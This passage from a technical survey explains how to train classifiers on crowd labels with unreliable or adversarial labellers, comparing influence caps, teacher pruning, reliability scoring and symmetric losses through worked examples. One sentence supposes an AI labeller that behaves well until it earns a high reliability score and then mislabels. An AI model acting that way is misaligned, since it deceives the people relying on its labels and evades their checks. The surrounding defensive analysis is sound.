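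The specialist's labels have to overcome what all the other labels imply about "bank", so they need a lot of weight. Their average is 0.8, against 0.4 for the other teachers and 0.5 overall. At $\epsilon = 1$ the specialist's limit is about 0.61. The cap lowers their required margin to $-0.13$ and raises everyone else's to 1.38:

| | $w$ | Score, finance articles | Score, nature articles |
|---|---|---|---|
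| Plain SVM | $(1,\ -2)$ | 1 | −1 |
| Capped SVM, $\epsilon = 1$ | $(1.38,\ -1.25)$ | 1.38 | 0.13 |

The capped SVM gets every nature article wrong. If the proportions stay the same, this happens whenever each teacher has more than 56 labels. The wrong score grows with more data, rising to 0.5 at 400 labels per teacher.

The specialist would have a positive $\nu_t$, just like an evil teacher. An employer who assigns the tasks can tell them apart by giving the suspect a random sample of ordinary examples. An honest specialist should do about as well on these as everyone else, whereas an evil teacher who keeps flipping labels won't. However, an evil teacher who guesses that this is a test may label the sample correctly.

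Another option is to compare teachers only with others who labelled the same topic. If the examples *within* each topic are assigned at random, the honest teachers in that topic are again interchangeable. But this needs several teachers per topic, because a teacher who supplies nearly all of a topic's labels also largely determines its average. In Dekel and Shamir's test with topic teachers, only articles with more than one of the narrower codes could go to different teachers.

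### An evil majority

Suppose evil teachers hold 60% of the labels and flip all of them. Now imagine a second world in which every true label is reversed and the good and evil teachers swap roles. The learner receives exactly the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same classifier. If that classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples in one world, it is wrong on 90% in the other. No method can have an error rate below 50% in both worlds. The learner can tell them apart only with outside information, such as a few trusted labels or the assumption that most labels come from good teachers.

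The cap then makes matters worse, because it works against teachers who disagree with the majority. Reversing every label leaves the SVM's dual problem unchanged, since the labels enter it only as products $y_iy_j$, so the dual variables stay the same and only the sign of $w$ changes. With 60% of labels flipped, the classifier contradicts the good teachers, and their averages reach the cap. In the simple case with identical instances, weak regularisation and no slack, the required margin would be $-5$ for the good teachers and $5$ for the evil ones.

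The mirror argument requires most labels to be wrong, which may not be the case even when most teachers are evil. If 60% of the labels come from people who answer at random, about half of those are right by luck. Only about 30% of all labels are wrong, so the true pattern is still more common. This is why Chen and colleagues could report promising results with mostly irresponsible teachers.

Even when most labels are correct overall, most labels for some kinds of example may be wrong. Suppose the data contain eleven examples of a rare type, and evil teachers flip the label of every example they receive. If they label 25% of the data, random assignment gives them most of those eleven about 3% of the time. If they label 40%, the chance rises to about a quarter. A large data set usually contains many rare types, so some may end up with mostly wrong labels.

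## Is it better to remove bad teachers outright?

Removing a teacher works better than capping him when most of his labels are wrong and he has given enough of them to show it. When teachers have few labels each, or are only partly unreliable, removal also costs a lot of good labels. Teacher pruning, from Dekel and Shamir's *Vox Populi*, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the labels.
2. For each teacher, find the share of their labels that this classifier contradicts.
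3. Delete every label from any teacher whose share is above a threshold $T$.
4. Train a new classifier on the remaining labels.

The first classifier substitutes for repeated labelling. Each example has only one label, but a classifier fitted to the whole data set combines many teachers' labels for similar examples.

In the earlier example with twenty labels, the plain SVM contradicts three of the evil teacher's five labels and at most one of any good teacher's five. Any threshold from 0.2 to just under 0.6 therefore removes only the evil teacher. Retraining then corrects the classification of the rare type, with a score of 0.67 compared with 0.13 for the capped SVM.

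### Why a handful of labels can be enough

One label is very weak evidence of whether a teacher is reliable. But pruning only has to improve the crowd on average, which it can do even if it wrongly keeps or removes many teachers.

A teacher's disagreement rate is the share of their labels that the classifier would contradict in the long run. Suppose these rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and each teacher has given one label. Teachers whose label matches the classifier's have an average rate of one third, and the others average two thirds. Removing the second group discards many decent teachers, but it lowers the average rate from one half to one third.

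More generally, if the classifier contradicts $j$ of a teacher's $V$ labels, the teacher's expected disagreement rate is $(1+j)/(2+V)$. A teacher survives if $j$ is at most $\lfloor VT\rfloor$, which is $VT$ rounded down. Under the even spread, every value of $j$ up to that limit is equally likely, so the surviving teachers with $V$ labels have an average rate of

$$\frac{1+\lfloor VT\rfloor/2}{2+V}.$$

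Dekel and Shamir's bound averages this expression over the survivors. If $m$ labels go to $k$ teachers at random, the chance that a survivor has $v$ labels is proportional to

$$\left(\frac mk\right)^v\frac{\lfloor vT\rfloor+1}{(v+1)!}.$$

With $T=0.25$ and an average of one label per teacher, survivors with 0, 1, 2 and 3 labels have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24. Their expected rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Survivors with more labels hardly affect the weighted average, which is 0.42. The average stays above 1/3 because more than a third of the teachers receive no labels, and the learner has no grounds for removing them.

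| Average labels per teacher | Disagreement rate before | Bound after pruning | Teachers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 34% |
| very many | 0.50 | 0.125 | 25% |

These figures ignore error terms that vanish as the crowd and the data grow together.

The even spread makes the mathematics easy but is an odd model of a crowd. If each teacher's error rate were the same on every instance, the crowd's labels would be correct only half the time on average, and the first classifier would have nothing to learn. Dekel and Shamir also give a formula for any other spread, though evaluating it generally requires a computer. Suppose three quarters of the teachers have a disagreement rate of 0.10 and the rest guess, so that the average rate is 0.20. With $T=0.25$ and one label per teacher, pruning keeps 91% of the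 better teachers and 61% of the guessers, and the average rate among those kept is 0.17. With four labels per teacher, it keeps 87% and 23%, and the average falls to 0.13.

Dekel and Shamir also prove that, whatever the spread, pruning raises the average disagreement rate by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. This is because a teacher with a higher disagreement rate is always less likely to survive, so pruning tends to leave teachers with lower rates. If all teachers are equally good, pruning changes nothing on average.

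The claim that pruning can't hurt applies only to the disagreement rate. If the teachers are all equally good, pruning removes some of them just because they were unlucky, and the new classifier, trained on less data, may well be worse.

### Choosing the threshold

A disagreement may be the classifier's fault. If the classifier is wrong on a share $c$ of instances, and a teacher mislabels a share $p$ of every kind of instance, the formula for symmetric noise gives their disagreement rate:

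$$c+p\,(1-2c).$$

With $c=0.2$, a guesser's rate is 50%, halfway between the rates of a perfect teacher and a teacher who flips every label. The ranking of teachers is correct as long as $c$ is below one half, so the first classifier can be fairly poor. If a teacher's mistakes depend on the instance, the formula no longer holds exactly, and a classifier that is wrong on the same instances as the teacher makes that teacher look better.

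Dekel and Shamir suggest setting the threshold $T$ to the classifier's error rate plus the crowd's average error rate. Any teacher whose long-run rate of disagreement with the classifier is above that sum must be worse than average, whichever examples they mislabel. Estimating the sum requires a small set of examples with trusted labels.

This rule is cautious. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of instances and the average teacher on 20%, $T$ is 0.3. By the formula above, the learner then removes a teacher with many labels only if they mislabel more than 25%. The rule can also fail to remove guessers. A guesser disagrees with any classifier half the time, so if the two error rates add up to one half, the learner is as likely to keep a guesser with many labels as to remove them. If the sum is higher, the learner will probably keep them.

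Pruning also fails if the first classifier is so flexible that it memorises its training labels. It then agrees with every teacher, so no threshold can separate the good teachers from the bad.

### Cleaning each half of the data with the other

If every teacher gives only one label, pruning deletes the labels that the first classifier disagrees with. The remaining labels all agree with it, so the second classifier mostly learns to repeat the first one's predictions, including its mistakes. The effect is weaker when teachers give more labels, but the remaining labels still aren't a fresh random sample, which the usual guarantees about new examples require.

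Dekel and Shamir's remedy is to split the data at random into two halves, train a classifier on each half, and use it to list the bad teachers in that half. They then delete from each half the labels of teachers on the other half's list, join the two cleaned halves, and train a new classifier on them. Whether a label survives depends only on data from the other half, so any standard guarantee still applies, with a slightly larger error term. (The paper's formula for this term multiplies the permitted failure probability by a factor when it should divide the probability by that factor.) The guarantee covers how well the new classifier matches the labels that the surviving teachers would give on new examples. If those teachers are wrong, the classifier may reproduce their mistakes.

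The drawback is that the learner judges each teacher on only about half of their labels. In the table above, this raises the bound from 0.42 to 0.46 when teachers average one label each, and from 0.25 to 0.34 when they average four. A teacher with exactly one label is never removed, because the other half contains no label to judge them by. This matters for the search log, where spammers can open as many accounts as they like.

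### The test on Mechanical Turk

For their test on Mechanical Turk, Dekel and Shamir collected over 8,000 pairs of a search query and a web address, such as "doggy treats" and a pet shop's site. Fifteen teachers labelled each pair by whether the site was relevant to the query, which gave more than 120,000 labels from 375 teachers. Dekel and Shamir treated the majority label for each pair as the truth.

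The pruning method used only one label per pair, chosen at random, or about 21 labels for the average teacher. Overall, 35% of the labels were wrong. Dekel and Shamir suspect that the teachers who were right about half the time were bots answering at random. They trained a linear SVM, removed teachers at every threshold from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over 1,000 random choices of labels. Removing half the data cut the share of wrong labels from 35% to 27%.

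The busiest teachers were split into several imaginary ones to test pruning with less evidence per teacher. The results were slightly worse with 881 teachers and typically 14 labels each, and clearly worse with 2,509 teachers and about four labels each. Even in the second case, pruning still reduced the noise.

They didn't report whether a classifier trained on the cleaned labels made fewer mistakes. A rough calculation suggests a modest gain. With symmetric noise at rate $\eta$, the difference between two classifiers' error rates, as measured on the noisy labels, is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, so the value of $n$ labels is roughly proportional to $n(1-2\eta)^2$. That gives 720 for 8,000 labels at 35% noise and 846 for 4,000 at 27%, an improvement of about 18%. If the noise had fallen only to 29%, the loss of data would have cancelled the benefit.

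The majority vote is also an imperfect standard. If each label were independently wrong 35% of the time, the majority of fifteen labels would be wrong on 11% of the pairs.

Dekel and Shamir tried every value of $T$, so their test doesn't show how to choose it either. With 35% of labels wrong, the suggested rule gives a threshold below one half only if the SVM is wrong on fewer than 15% of pairs, and they don't report the SVM's error rate.

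### Removal compared with the cap

Pruning can remove all of a bad teacher's influence, while the cap only limits it. So pruning should do better against teachers who label hundreds of examples and flip every label, but Dekel and Shamir didn't compare the two methods.

Pruning can also harm honest specialists less than the cap does, because it depends on whether the classifier contradicts a label, not on how much weight the label needs. In the earlier example with finance and nature articles, where the cap ruined a correct classifier, pruning would find no disagreements and leave the data unchanged. But if the first classifier gets a specialist's topic wrong, pruning may delete nearly all the labels on that topic, while the cap would keep some of their influence.

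A teacher who mislabels only some examples can mislabel more of them under a fixed threshold than under the cap. With $T=0.25$, a teacher with 1,100 labels can mislabel 275 if the classifier agrees with the rest, compared with 40 in the similar example for the cap. Lowering $T$ closes this gap for teachers with many labels, but it removes more honest teachers with few labels because $T$, unlike the cap's slack, doesn't adjust for the number of labels. At $T=0.25$, a teacher with three labels and a 10% disagreement rate already has a 27% chance of removal, since one disagreement is enough.

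Both methods fail if the evil teacher in the twenty-label example labels his three common instances correctly and flips only his two rare ones. The plain SVM still gets the rare type wrong, so it now agrees with all five of his labels and disagrees with the one good teacher who labelled a rare instance. A threshold below 0.2 would remove that good teacher. The cap at $\epsilon=0.5$ has no effect, because the evil teacher's average stays within his limit.

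The theory behind pruning also assumes a weaker opponent, because each teacher must decide how to label before seeing any data. The theorems for the cap hold even if the evil teachers study their examples together before choosing the labels.

### Scoring teachers instead of removing them

A learner can also score each teacher and weight their labels accordingly. *Support Vector Machine-based approach for multi-labelers problems* (Murillo, Peluffo and Castellanos, 2013) adapted the teacher-dependent margin SVM to a panel of experts who all label the same examples. The method trains an SVM on one reference label per example and gives each expert a penalty, which should be low if the expert's labels fit well. In the paper's equations, the penalties merge with the SVM's shortfalls before training, and the learner calculates them only afterwards from the finished classifier, so they rate the experts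 without changing the classifier.

Murillo and colleagues tried this on 156 recordings of children saying the vowel "a", which three speech therapists had judged for hypernasality (too much sound through the nose). The therapists' penalties were 1, 0.58 and 0.46, and their performance scores were 0.72, 0.83 and 0.87, so larger penalties went with lower scores. But the reference was the majority vote of the same three therapists, and the formula for the penalties already includes agreement with that reference. If the performance scores are plain accuracies, the therapists disagreed with the majority on 28%, 17% and 13% of recordings. Only one of three can be outvoted at a time, so the panel would have been split on 58% of recordings. A therapist who was right when the other two were wrong would count as wrong. Murillo and colleagues acknowledge that a simple average may be a poor reference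 when many labellers are wrong.

The standard way to infer reliability from repeated labels goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. It gives each teacher a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each true class. The learner starts from majority votes, estimates the matrices, uses them to re-estimate the true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one teacher is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and the two classes are equally common. If the first says $+1$ and the others say $-1$, the odds in favour of $+1$ are $9$ to $1.5\times1.5$, or 4 to 1, so the label is $+1$ with probability 0.8 even though the majority chose $-1$.

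These estimates can guide pruning. *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) describes earlier work that turned each worker's matrix into a single quality score and removed workers who scored badly. It also describes a 2010 method by Raykar and colleagues that learns the classifier and the teachers' expertise together, using each example's features to help infer which teachers labelled it correctly.

Dawid and Skene's procedure fails when each example has only one label, because the majority vote is then that label and every teacher appears to be always right. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) instead compare each teacher with a classifier trained on all the labels, as pruning does, but then retrain with weighted labels rather than deleting any. If the two classes are equally common and a teacher is right with probability $p$ on both, the teacher's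 label counts with weight $p$ for the class named and $1-p$ for the other. A label from a teacher who guesses at random counts equally for both. A teacher who is right only 10% of the time still contributes, because the learner in effect reverses his labels, which neither pruning nor the cap can do. However, if a teacher is usually right but lies about a few chosen examples, those false labels also get a high weight.

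In a test with 50,000 images in ten classes, Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 teachers who were either always right or guessing. With one label per image, their method did nearly as well as a version that knew the teachers' true reliability. Each teacher had about 500 labels there, which is far more than most search users supply. (Their theorem asks for even more: about 48,000 labels per teacher for 100 teachers and 95% confidence.)

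The gains were smaller on real labels of the objects in photographs, with about nine teachers per image. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of reported objects that are in the photograph.

| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid and Skene's procedure | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues | 0.451 |
| True labels | 0.512 |

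When they fixed the total number of labels, labelling as many images as possible once each worked best. That supports Dekel and Shamir's complaint that repeated labelling wastes a budget. By contrast, Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that training on combined labels can lead to the best classifier in some problems where training on single labels fails, however much data there is. Their analysis of majority votes assumes that an example's labels are independent draws from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover evil teachers who collude.

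Later methods still learn reliability from single labels. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) reports recovering confusion matrices with one label per image, and *CROWDLAB* (2022) can use any trained classifier to score both labels and teachers. *REALM* (2026) learns each teacher's reliability while fine-tuning a language model, without trusted labels, and reports better results than combining the labels first.

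The teachers may now be AI models too. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) rates 18 labellers, including language and vision models, and its reliability estimates are typically within 2 to 4% of the labellers' actual accuracy. Such estimates can help find labellers that make ordinary mistakes, but not one that behaves well until it has earned a high score and then starts to mislabel.

On subjective questions, a low score may only mean that a teacher sees things differently. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) therefore model each person's judgements separately in *QuMAB* and treat disagreement as information. Even so, when they hired 15 students to label emotions in video clips, they first screened out two for carelessness.

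## Can a robust loss do the same without knowing who gave each label?

A robust loss can work without the teachers' identities when wrong labels are spread evenly across every kind of example, but not when most of the labels for one kind of example are wrong, because the mistake can then be detected only from the record of who gave each label. A robust loss is designed to limit the harm from wrong labels, usually by bounding how much any one label can contribute to the loss. All the methods below are source-blind, meaning they treat a label the same way whoever gave it.

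### A ceiling on the cost of a label

In a plain SVM, every label that the classifier contradicts has the maximum weight, however absurd the label looks. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, replace the hinge loss with the ramp loss, which stops rising once the margin $z$ falls below a chosen point $s$:

$$R_s(z)=\max\{0,1-z\}-\max\{0,s-z\}=\min\{1-s,\ \max\{0,1-z\}\}.$$

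With $s=-1$, the loss on any label is at most 2. The loss is the same at a margin of $-5$ as at $-6$, so a small change to the classifier doesn't affect the loss on a label with a margin of $-5$, and that label has zero weight.

Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, reach almost the same loss by a different route. They give each label a switch $\eta_i$ between 0 and 1, which training sets together with the classifier, and charge

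$$\eta_i\max\{0,1-z_i\}+1-\eta_i .$$

A label that is switched off has a loss of exactly 1. Switching it off therefore lowers its loss whenever its hinge loss is above 1, which happens when the classifier contradicts the label. With the best switches, each label's loss is $\min\{1,\max\{0,1-z\}\}$, the ramp loss with $s=0$. This amounts to pruning single labels instead of teachers.

Capping the loss makes it non-convex. The ramp loss is one convex function minus another, so the objective can have several local minima. Collobert and colleagues train in rounds. Each round finds the labels whose margin is below $s$ under the current classifier, removes their influence, and solves the ordinary SVM problem that remains. Training stops when the set of removed labels no longer changes, which always happens after a finite number of rounds. Starting from a plain SVM, the whole procedure took less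 than twice as long as training the plain SVM alone.

The result may still be a poor local minimum. In the earlier example, nine instances at $+1$ or $-1$ have correct labels, one instance at 10 has a wrong label, and the plain SVM gives $w=-0.1$. With $s=-1$, the best classifier is $w=1$, where the objective is 0.25, compared with 0.99 at $w=-0.1$. But at $w=-0.1$ no label has a margin below $-1$, so the procedure cancels nothing and stops immediately. With $s=0$ it does worse, because it cancels the nine correct labels and keeps the wrong one.

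Xu and colleagues avoid local minima by relaxing the problem to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with one row and one column per label. The relaxed problem only approximates the original, and in 2006 they could solve it for at most a few hundred examples.

### Random flips can ruin a convex loss

It would be simpler to keep a convex loss and hope that random mistakes cancel out. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that they may not. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, restate the result for convex losses that never increase with the margin and approach zero as it grows. For any such loss, there are data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which minimising the loss under symmetric label noise gives a linear classifier no better than random guessing. The noise rate can be as small as one likes.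 (The theorem also requires a differentiable loss, and the hinge loss has a kink at 1, but the next example shows the same failure.)

Suppose the true label is always $+1$. A quarter of the instances lie at $(25,0)$, half at $(1,-1)$ and a quarter at $(1,5)$. The classifier $w=(1,0)$ gives all of them a margin of at least 1, so its hinge loss on clean labels is zero.

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, each flipped label at $(25,0)$ has a loss of 26 under this classifier, and the average loss rises to 0.80. An SVM with very weak regularisation avoids most of that loss by cutting the first weight to 0.04. It then has to use the second weight to get a margin of 1 at $(1,5)$, and ends up at $w=(0.04,\ 0.192)$ with an average loss of 0.66. Instances at $(1,-1)$ now score $-0.152$, so the classifier is wrong on half of all instances, although 90% of the labels for each type were correct.

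Knowing who gave each label doesn't fix this. Suppose the flipped labels come from 10 of the 100 teachers, who flip every label they give, and each teacher labels many randomly assigned examples. The SVM disagrees with half of each teacher's labels, whether the teacher is good or evil, so pruning can't separate the two groups. The influence cap does respond to the evil teachers, but even with no slack it only moves the classifier to about $(0.044,\ 0.210)$, which makes the same mistakes.

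The example depends on one type of instance being far longer than the others, and scaling every instance to the same length would remove the problem. Talwar's results, described earlier, show that the hinge loss works well despite flipped labels on some well-spread data. More generally, Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible classifier, such as an SVM with a suitable kernel, can learn the right answer from labels with symmetric noise even with an ordinary convex loss, although it needs more data.

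### Losses that symmetric noise leaves intact

A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $C$ for every margin $z$. Flipping a label turns a margin of $z$ into $-z$. If every label flips with probability $\rho$, the expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\big[(1-\rho)\,\ell(z)+\rho\,\ell(-z)\big]
&=\mathbb E\big[(1-\rho)\,\ell(z)+\rho\,(C-\ell(z))\big]\\
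&=(1-2\rho)\,\mathbb E[\ell(z)]+\rho\,C .
\end{aligned}$$

The noisy risk is $1-2\rho$ times the clean risk plus a constant. If $\rho$ is below one half, both have the same minimiser, and the learner doesn't need to know $\rho$. The proof works for any set of classifiers, linear or not. Counting mistakes is a symmetric loss with $C=1$, which gives the formula from Diochnos for how often a classifier disagrees with noisy labels.

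Regularisation changes this slightly, because noise multiplies the loss by $1-2\rho$ but leaves the term $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ unchanged. Training therefore behaves as if the labels were clean and $\lambda$ were $1/(1-2\rho)$ times as large. At 40% noise, $\lambda$ is effectively five times as large, and the user would have to lower it to compensate.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, credit Ghosh and colleagues with introducing the symmetry condition for two classes in 2015, and list the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses as examples. The ramp loss satisfies the condition only at $s=-1$. For any $s\le 0$, $R_s(z)+R_s(-z)$ is $1-s$ at a large positive margin and 2 at zero, so the sum is constant only if $s=-1$. The loss of Xu and colleagues has $s=0$, so it isn't symmetric.

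No convex loss that levels off at zero can be symmetric. If $\ell(z)=C-\ell(-z)$ and $\ell$ is convex, then $\ell$ is also concave, so its graph must be a straight line. The only useful candidate, up to scale and a constant, is the unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues:

$$\ell(z)=1-z .$$

It is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. A label with a margin of 3 has a loss of $-2$, which counts in the classifier's favour. (The two halves add up to 2, not to 0 as the paper states, but any constant will do.)

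The next table shows how heavily a label weighs at different margins, as a share of the maximum $1/m$:

| Margin | Hinge | Ramp, $s=-1$ | Ramp, $s=0$ | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A symmetric loss gives the same weight at margins $z$ and $-z$. A correct and a flipped label on the same instance therefore have equal and opposite effects on the classifier, and the net effect favours the correct labels because there are more of them. Under the hinge loss, a correct label at margin 3 has zero weight, but a flipped label on the same instance still has full weight. That imbalance caused the failure above. The ramp loss removes it by giving the flipped label zero weight too, and the unhinged loss by giving the correct label full weight.

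With the usual regularisation term, the unhinged classifier is the average of all the $y_ix_i$ divided by $\lambda$, so it needs no iterative training. In the example with three types of instance, this average is $(7,\ 0.75)$ on clean labels and about 0.8 times that on noisy ones, and both classify everything correctly. A plain SVM gives the same classifier when $\lambda$ is larger than the squared length of the longest instance. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that strong regularisation makes most standard learners robust to symmetric noise. As an earlier section showed, the influence cap has no effect when $\lambda$ is that large.

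Robustness here means only that noise makes no difference to the classifier, which may be bad even without noise. In the earlier example with finance and nature articles, where all labels were correct, the unhinged classifier is proportional to $(0.5,\ -0.25)$ and gets every nature article wrong. The square loss $(1-z)^2$ isn't symmetric, but van Rooyen and colleagues credit Manwani and Sastry with showing that it too resists symmetric noise. For a linear classifier, this is because noise multiplies the optimal $w$ by $1-2\rho$ without changing its direction. The square-loss classifier gets the nature articles right. But in the example with three types, it gives the instances at $(1,-1)$ a negative score even with clean labels, because the loss penalises the long instances for margins that are too large.

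### Telling the learner how often labels flip

If the learner has an estimate of $\rho$, it can correct any loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a correction due to Natarajan and colleagues:

$$\bar\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(z)-\rho\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\rho}.$$

The corrected loss has the same expected value on noisy labels as $\ell$ has on clean ones. For a symmetric loss, the correction only rescales and shifts the loss, which also shows why such losses don't require $\rho$. The hinge loss is no longer convex after correction.

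Biggio and colleagues, in the 2011 study of SVMs under adversarial label noise mentioned earlier, kept the problem convex by changing the dual. The labels enter the dual only through products $y_iy_j$. If each label flips independently with probability $\mu$, a random flip multiplies a label by $1-2\mu$ on average, and the product of two different labels by $(1-2\mu)^2$. The product of a label with itself is always 1. Replacing the products with these averages gives

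$$\max_\alpha\ \sum_i\alpha_i-\frac1{2\lambda}\Big[(1-2\mu)^2\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i\Big\|^2+\big(1-(1-2\mu)^2\big)\sum_i\alpha_i^2\|x_i\|^2\Big],$$

with each $\alpha_i$ still between 0 and $1/m$. The last sum makes it expensive to put a lot of weight on one label, especially one on a long instance. Training therefore spreads the weight over more labels, and Weerasinghe and colleagues note that each example becomes more likely to be a support vector. As $\mu$ approaches one half, all labels on instances of equal length get the same weight, and the classifier points in the same direction as the unhinged one.

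This works well on the ten labels with one long instance. With $\mu=0.1$, the classifier moves from $-0.1$ to about 1.3 and gets the nine correctly labelled instances right. The unhinged loss fails on the same data because the single instance at 10 outweighs the other nine.

However, the benefit fades as the data set grows. The last sum can't exceed $R^2/m$, where $R$ is the length of the longest instance. Once $m$ is much larger than $R^2/\lambda$, the method is close to a plain SVM with $\lambda$ divided by $(1-2\mu)^2$. A user with a large data set could get nearly the same classifier by tuning the $\lambda$ of a plain SVM.

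### The 2009 experiment without the teachers' names

The symmetric losses are directly relevant to the main RCV1 test because it deals examples to teachers at random. A learner that ignores the teachers' identities therefore faces symmetric label noise, at a rate equal to the evil teachers' share of the labels. Dekel and Shamir use the same equivalence in *Vox Populi*, where they treat a crowd with randomly dealt examples as a single labeller who gives a random teacher's answer for each example.

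The flips aren't quite independent, because the number of labels each evil teacher holds limits how many flips there can be. This doesn't affect the argument, because for any fixed classifier, the training loss averaged over all possible deals is still exactly $(1-2q)$ times the clean training loss plus $qC$, where $q$ is the evil share.

The teacher-dependent margin SVM had its best result in an experiment that symmetric losses, which ignore who gave each label, are designed to handle. Dekel and Shamir mention algorithms that withstand particular kinds of label noise, but set them aside because they don't use teacher identities. Ignoring those identities may not have been a handicap in this test.

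Identities would still have been worth something, because a symmetric loss aims at the right classifier but learns more slowly. By the rough rule from the previous section, $n$ labels with symmetric noise are worth about $n(1-2q)^2$ clean ones. A learner that removed exactly the evil teachers would keep $n(1-q)$ clean labels. For 100,000 labels:

| Evil share | Symmetric loss on all labels | Evil teachers removed |
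|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 | 90,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 80,000 |
| 30% | 16,000 | 70,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 60,000 |

At 10% the difference is small, but at 40% it is fifteenfold. How much this matters depends on how many labels the classifier needs. With a large archive, a few thousand effective labels may be enough for it to tell corporate from government news, but a small data set would have almost no effective labels left.

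The test with topic teachers is less favourable to source-blind losses. If the flip probability $\rho(x)$ depends on the instance, the same calculation turns the noisy risk into

$$\mathbb E\big[(1-2\rho(x))\,\ell(z)\big]+\text{a constant}.$$

Noisier examples count for less. If $\rho(x)$ is below one half everywhere and some available classifier has a clean loss of zero, the lowest possible, that classifier still minimises the noisy risk. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that the guarantees of Ghosh and colleagues need a similar condition when the noise is not uniform. But if an evil specialist alone labels a whole topic, $\rho(x)=1$ for every example in it. The factor is then $-1$, so the classifier lowers its noisy risk by getting those examples wrong.

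### What the identities add

The example with twenty labels shows this on a small scale. Its rare type has one correct label and two flipped ones, and no other label affects its score. If the classifier gives it a score of $v>0$, which is right, those three labels cost $\ell(v)+2\ell(-v)$. With $-v$, which is wrong, they cost $\ell(-v)+2\ell(v)$. The right answer costs more by

$$\ell(-v)-\ell(v)\ \ge\ 0$$

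for every loss that never increases with the margin. Regularisation treats $v$ and $-v$ alike, so the wrong sign always does at least as well. No choice of ceiling or of $\lambda$ changes this.

The influence cap with $\epsilon=0.5$ and teacher pruning both got the rare type right, because the evil teacher's flipped labels on *common* instances had revealed that he was unreliable. A method that doesn't know who gave each label needs a correct majority for each kind of example. Knowing the source lets a method use a correct majority on one kind of example to judge labels on another, provided that the bad teachers also mislabel examples of the first kind.

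When examples are assigned to teachers at random, a type with many examples is unlikely to get mostly wrong labels. If evil teachers give 40% of the labels, the chance of this falls from about a quarter for the earlier type with 11 examples to about 2% for a type with 101. So knowing who gave each label matters most for rare types.

The three constructed examples show that the methods have different weaknesses, but not how often each method fails on real data. The table's results for the ramp loss assume that training finds the global minimum.

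| Method | Three types, 10% random flips | Twenty labels, rare type | Finance and nature, no wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | half wrong | wrong | right |
| Influence cap | half wrong | right ($\epsilon=0.5$) | nature wrong ($\epsilon=1$) |
| Teacher pruning | half wrong | right | right |
| Ramp loss, $s=-1$ | right | wrong | right |
| Unhinged loss | right | wrong | nature wrong |
| Square loss | half wrong | wrong | right |

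None of them gets all three examples right, but combining teacher pruning with the ramp loss does. If the first classifier in pruning is trained with the ramp loss, it contradicts every evil label and no good label in the first example, so pruning removes exactly the evil teachers. In the other two examples, it contradicts the same labels as the plain SVM, so pruning works as before. An ordinary SVM trained on the remaining labels then gets all three examples right. *Vox Populi* assumes a convex loss in its theory, so its guarantees don't cover this version, which would need testing on real data.

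### Matching the method to the mistakes

Pruning remains the natural choice against teachers who flip hundreds of labels each. A symmetric loss also works if the examples were assigned to teachers at random, but it needs the extra labels shown above.

Symmetric losses are best suited to mistakes scattered across all the teachers. If every teacher mislabels 10% of examples at random, the teachers differ only by chance, so there is no reason to single any of them out with the cap or pruning.

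An attacker can weaken both the cap and pruning by splitting false labels over many accounts. Doing so gains nothing against a source-blind loss, because the result is the same whether 1,000 false labels come from one account or from 500. But such a loss doesn't help much against the search-engine optimiser, because he chooses which pages to click on. If most clicks on a page are his, a source-blind learner will predict that people like the page.

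Any method that discounts labels the classifier contradicts may also discard correct labels that are hard to fit. In the earlier example of finance and nature articles, still with $\lambda=0.1$ and no wrong labels, suppose the nature articles make up 15% of the data instead of a quarter. A plain SVM correctly gives them a score of $-0.5$, and so does the ramp loss with $s=-1$. With the ceiling at 1, as in the loss of Xu and colleagues, treating all the nature labels as outliers gives a lower objective (0.20 compared with 0.24), so the classifier wrongly gives these articles a score of 1. A lower ceiling protects better against wrong labels that the classifier contradicts strongly, but it also makes a small, unusual topic easier to discard.

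### What the published comparisons show

Collobert and colleagues compared the ramp loss with the hinge loss on four data sets, using a kernel and tuning both versions on validation data:

| Data set | Test error, hinge | Test error, ramp | Support vectors, hinge | Support vectors, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (artificial) | 8.8% | 8.8% | 983 | 865 |
| Banana (artificial) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1,029 | 891 |
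| USPS digits, 10% label noise | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3,317 | 601 |
| Adult | 15.1% | 15.0% | 11,347 | 4,588 |

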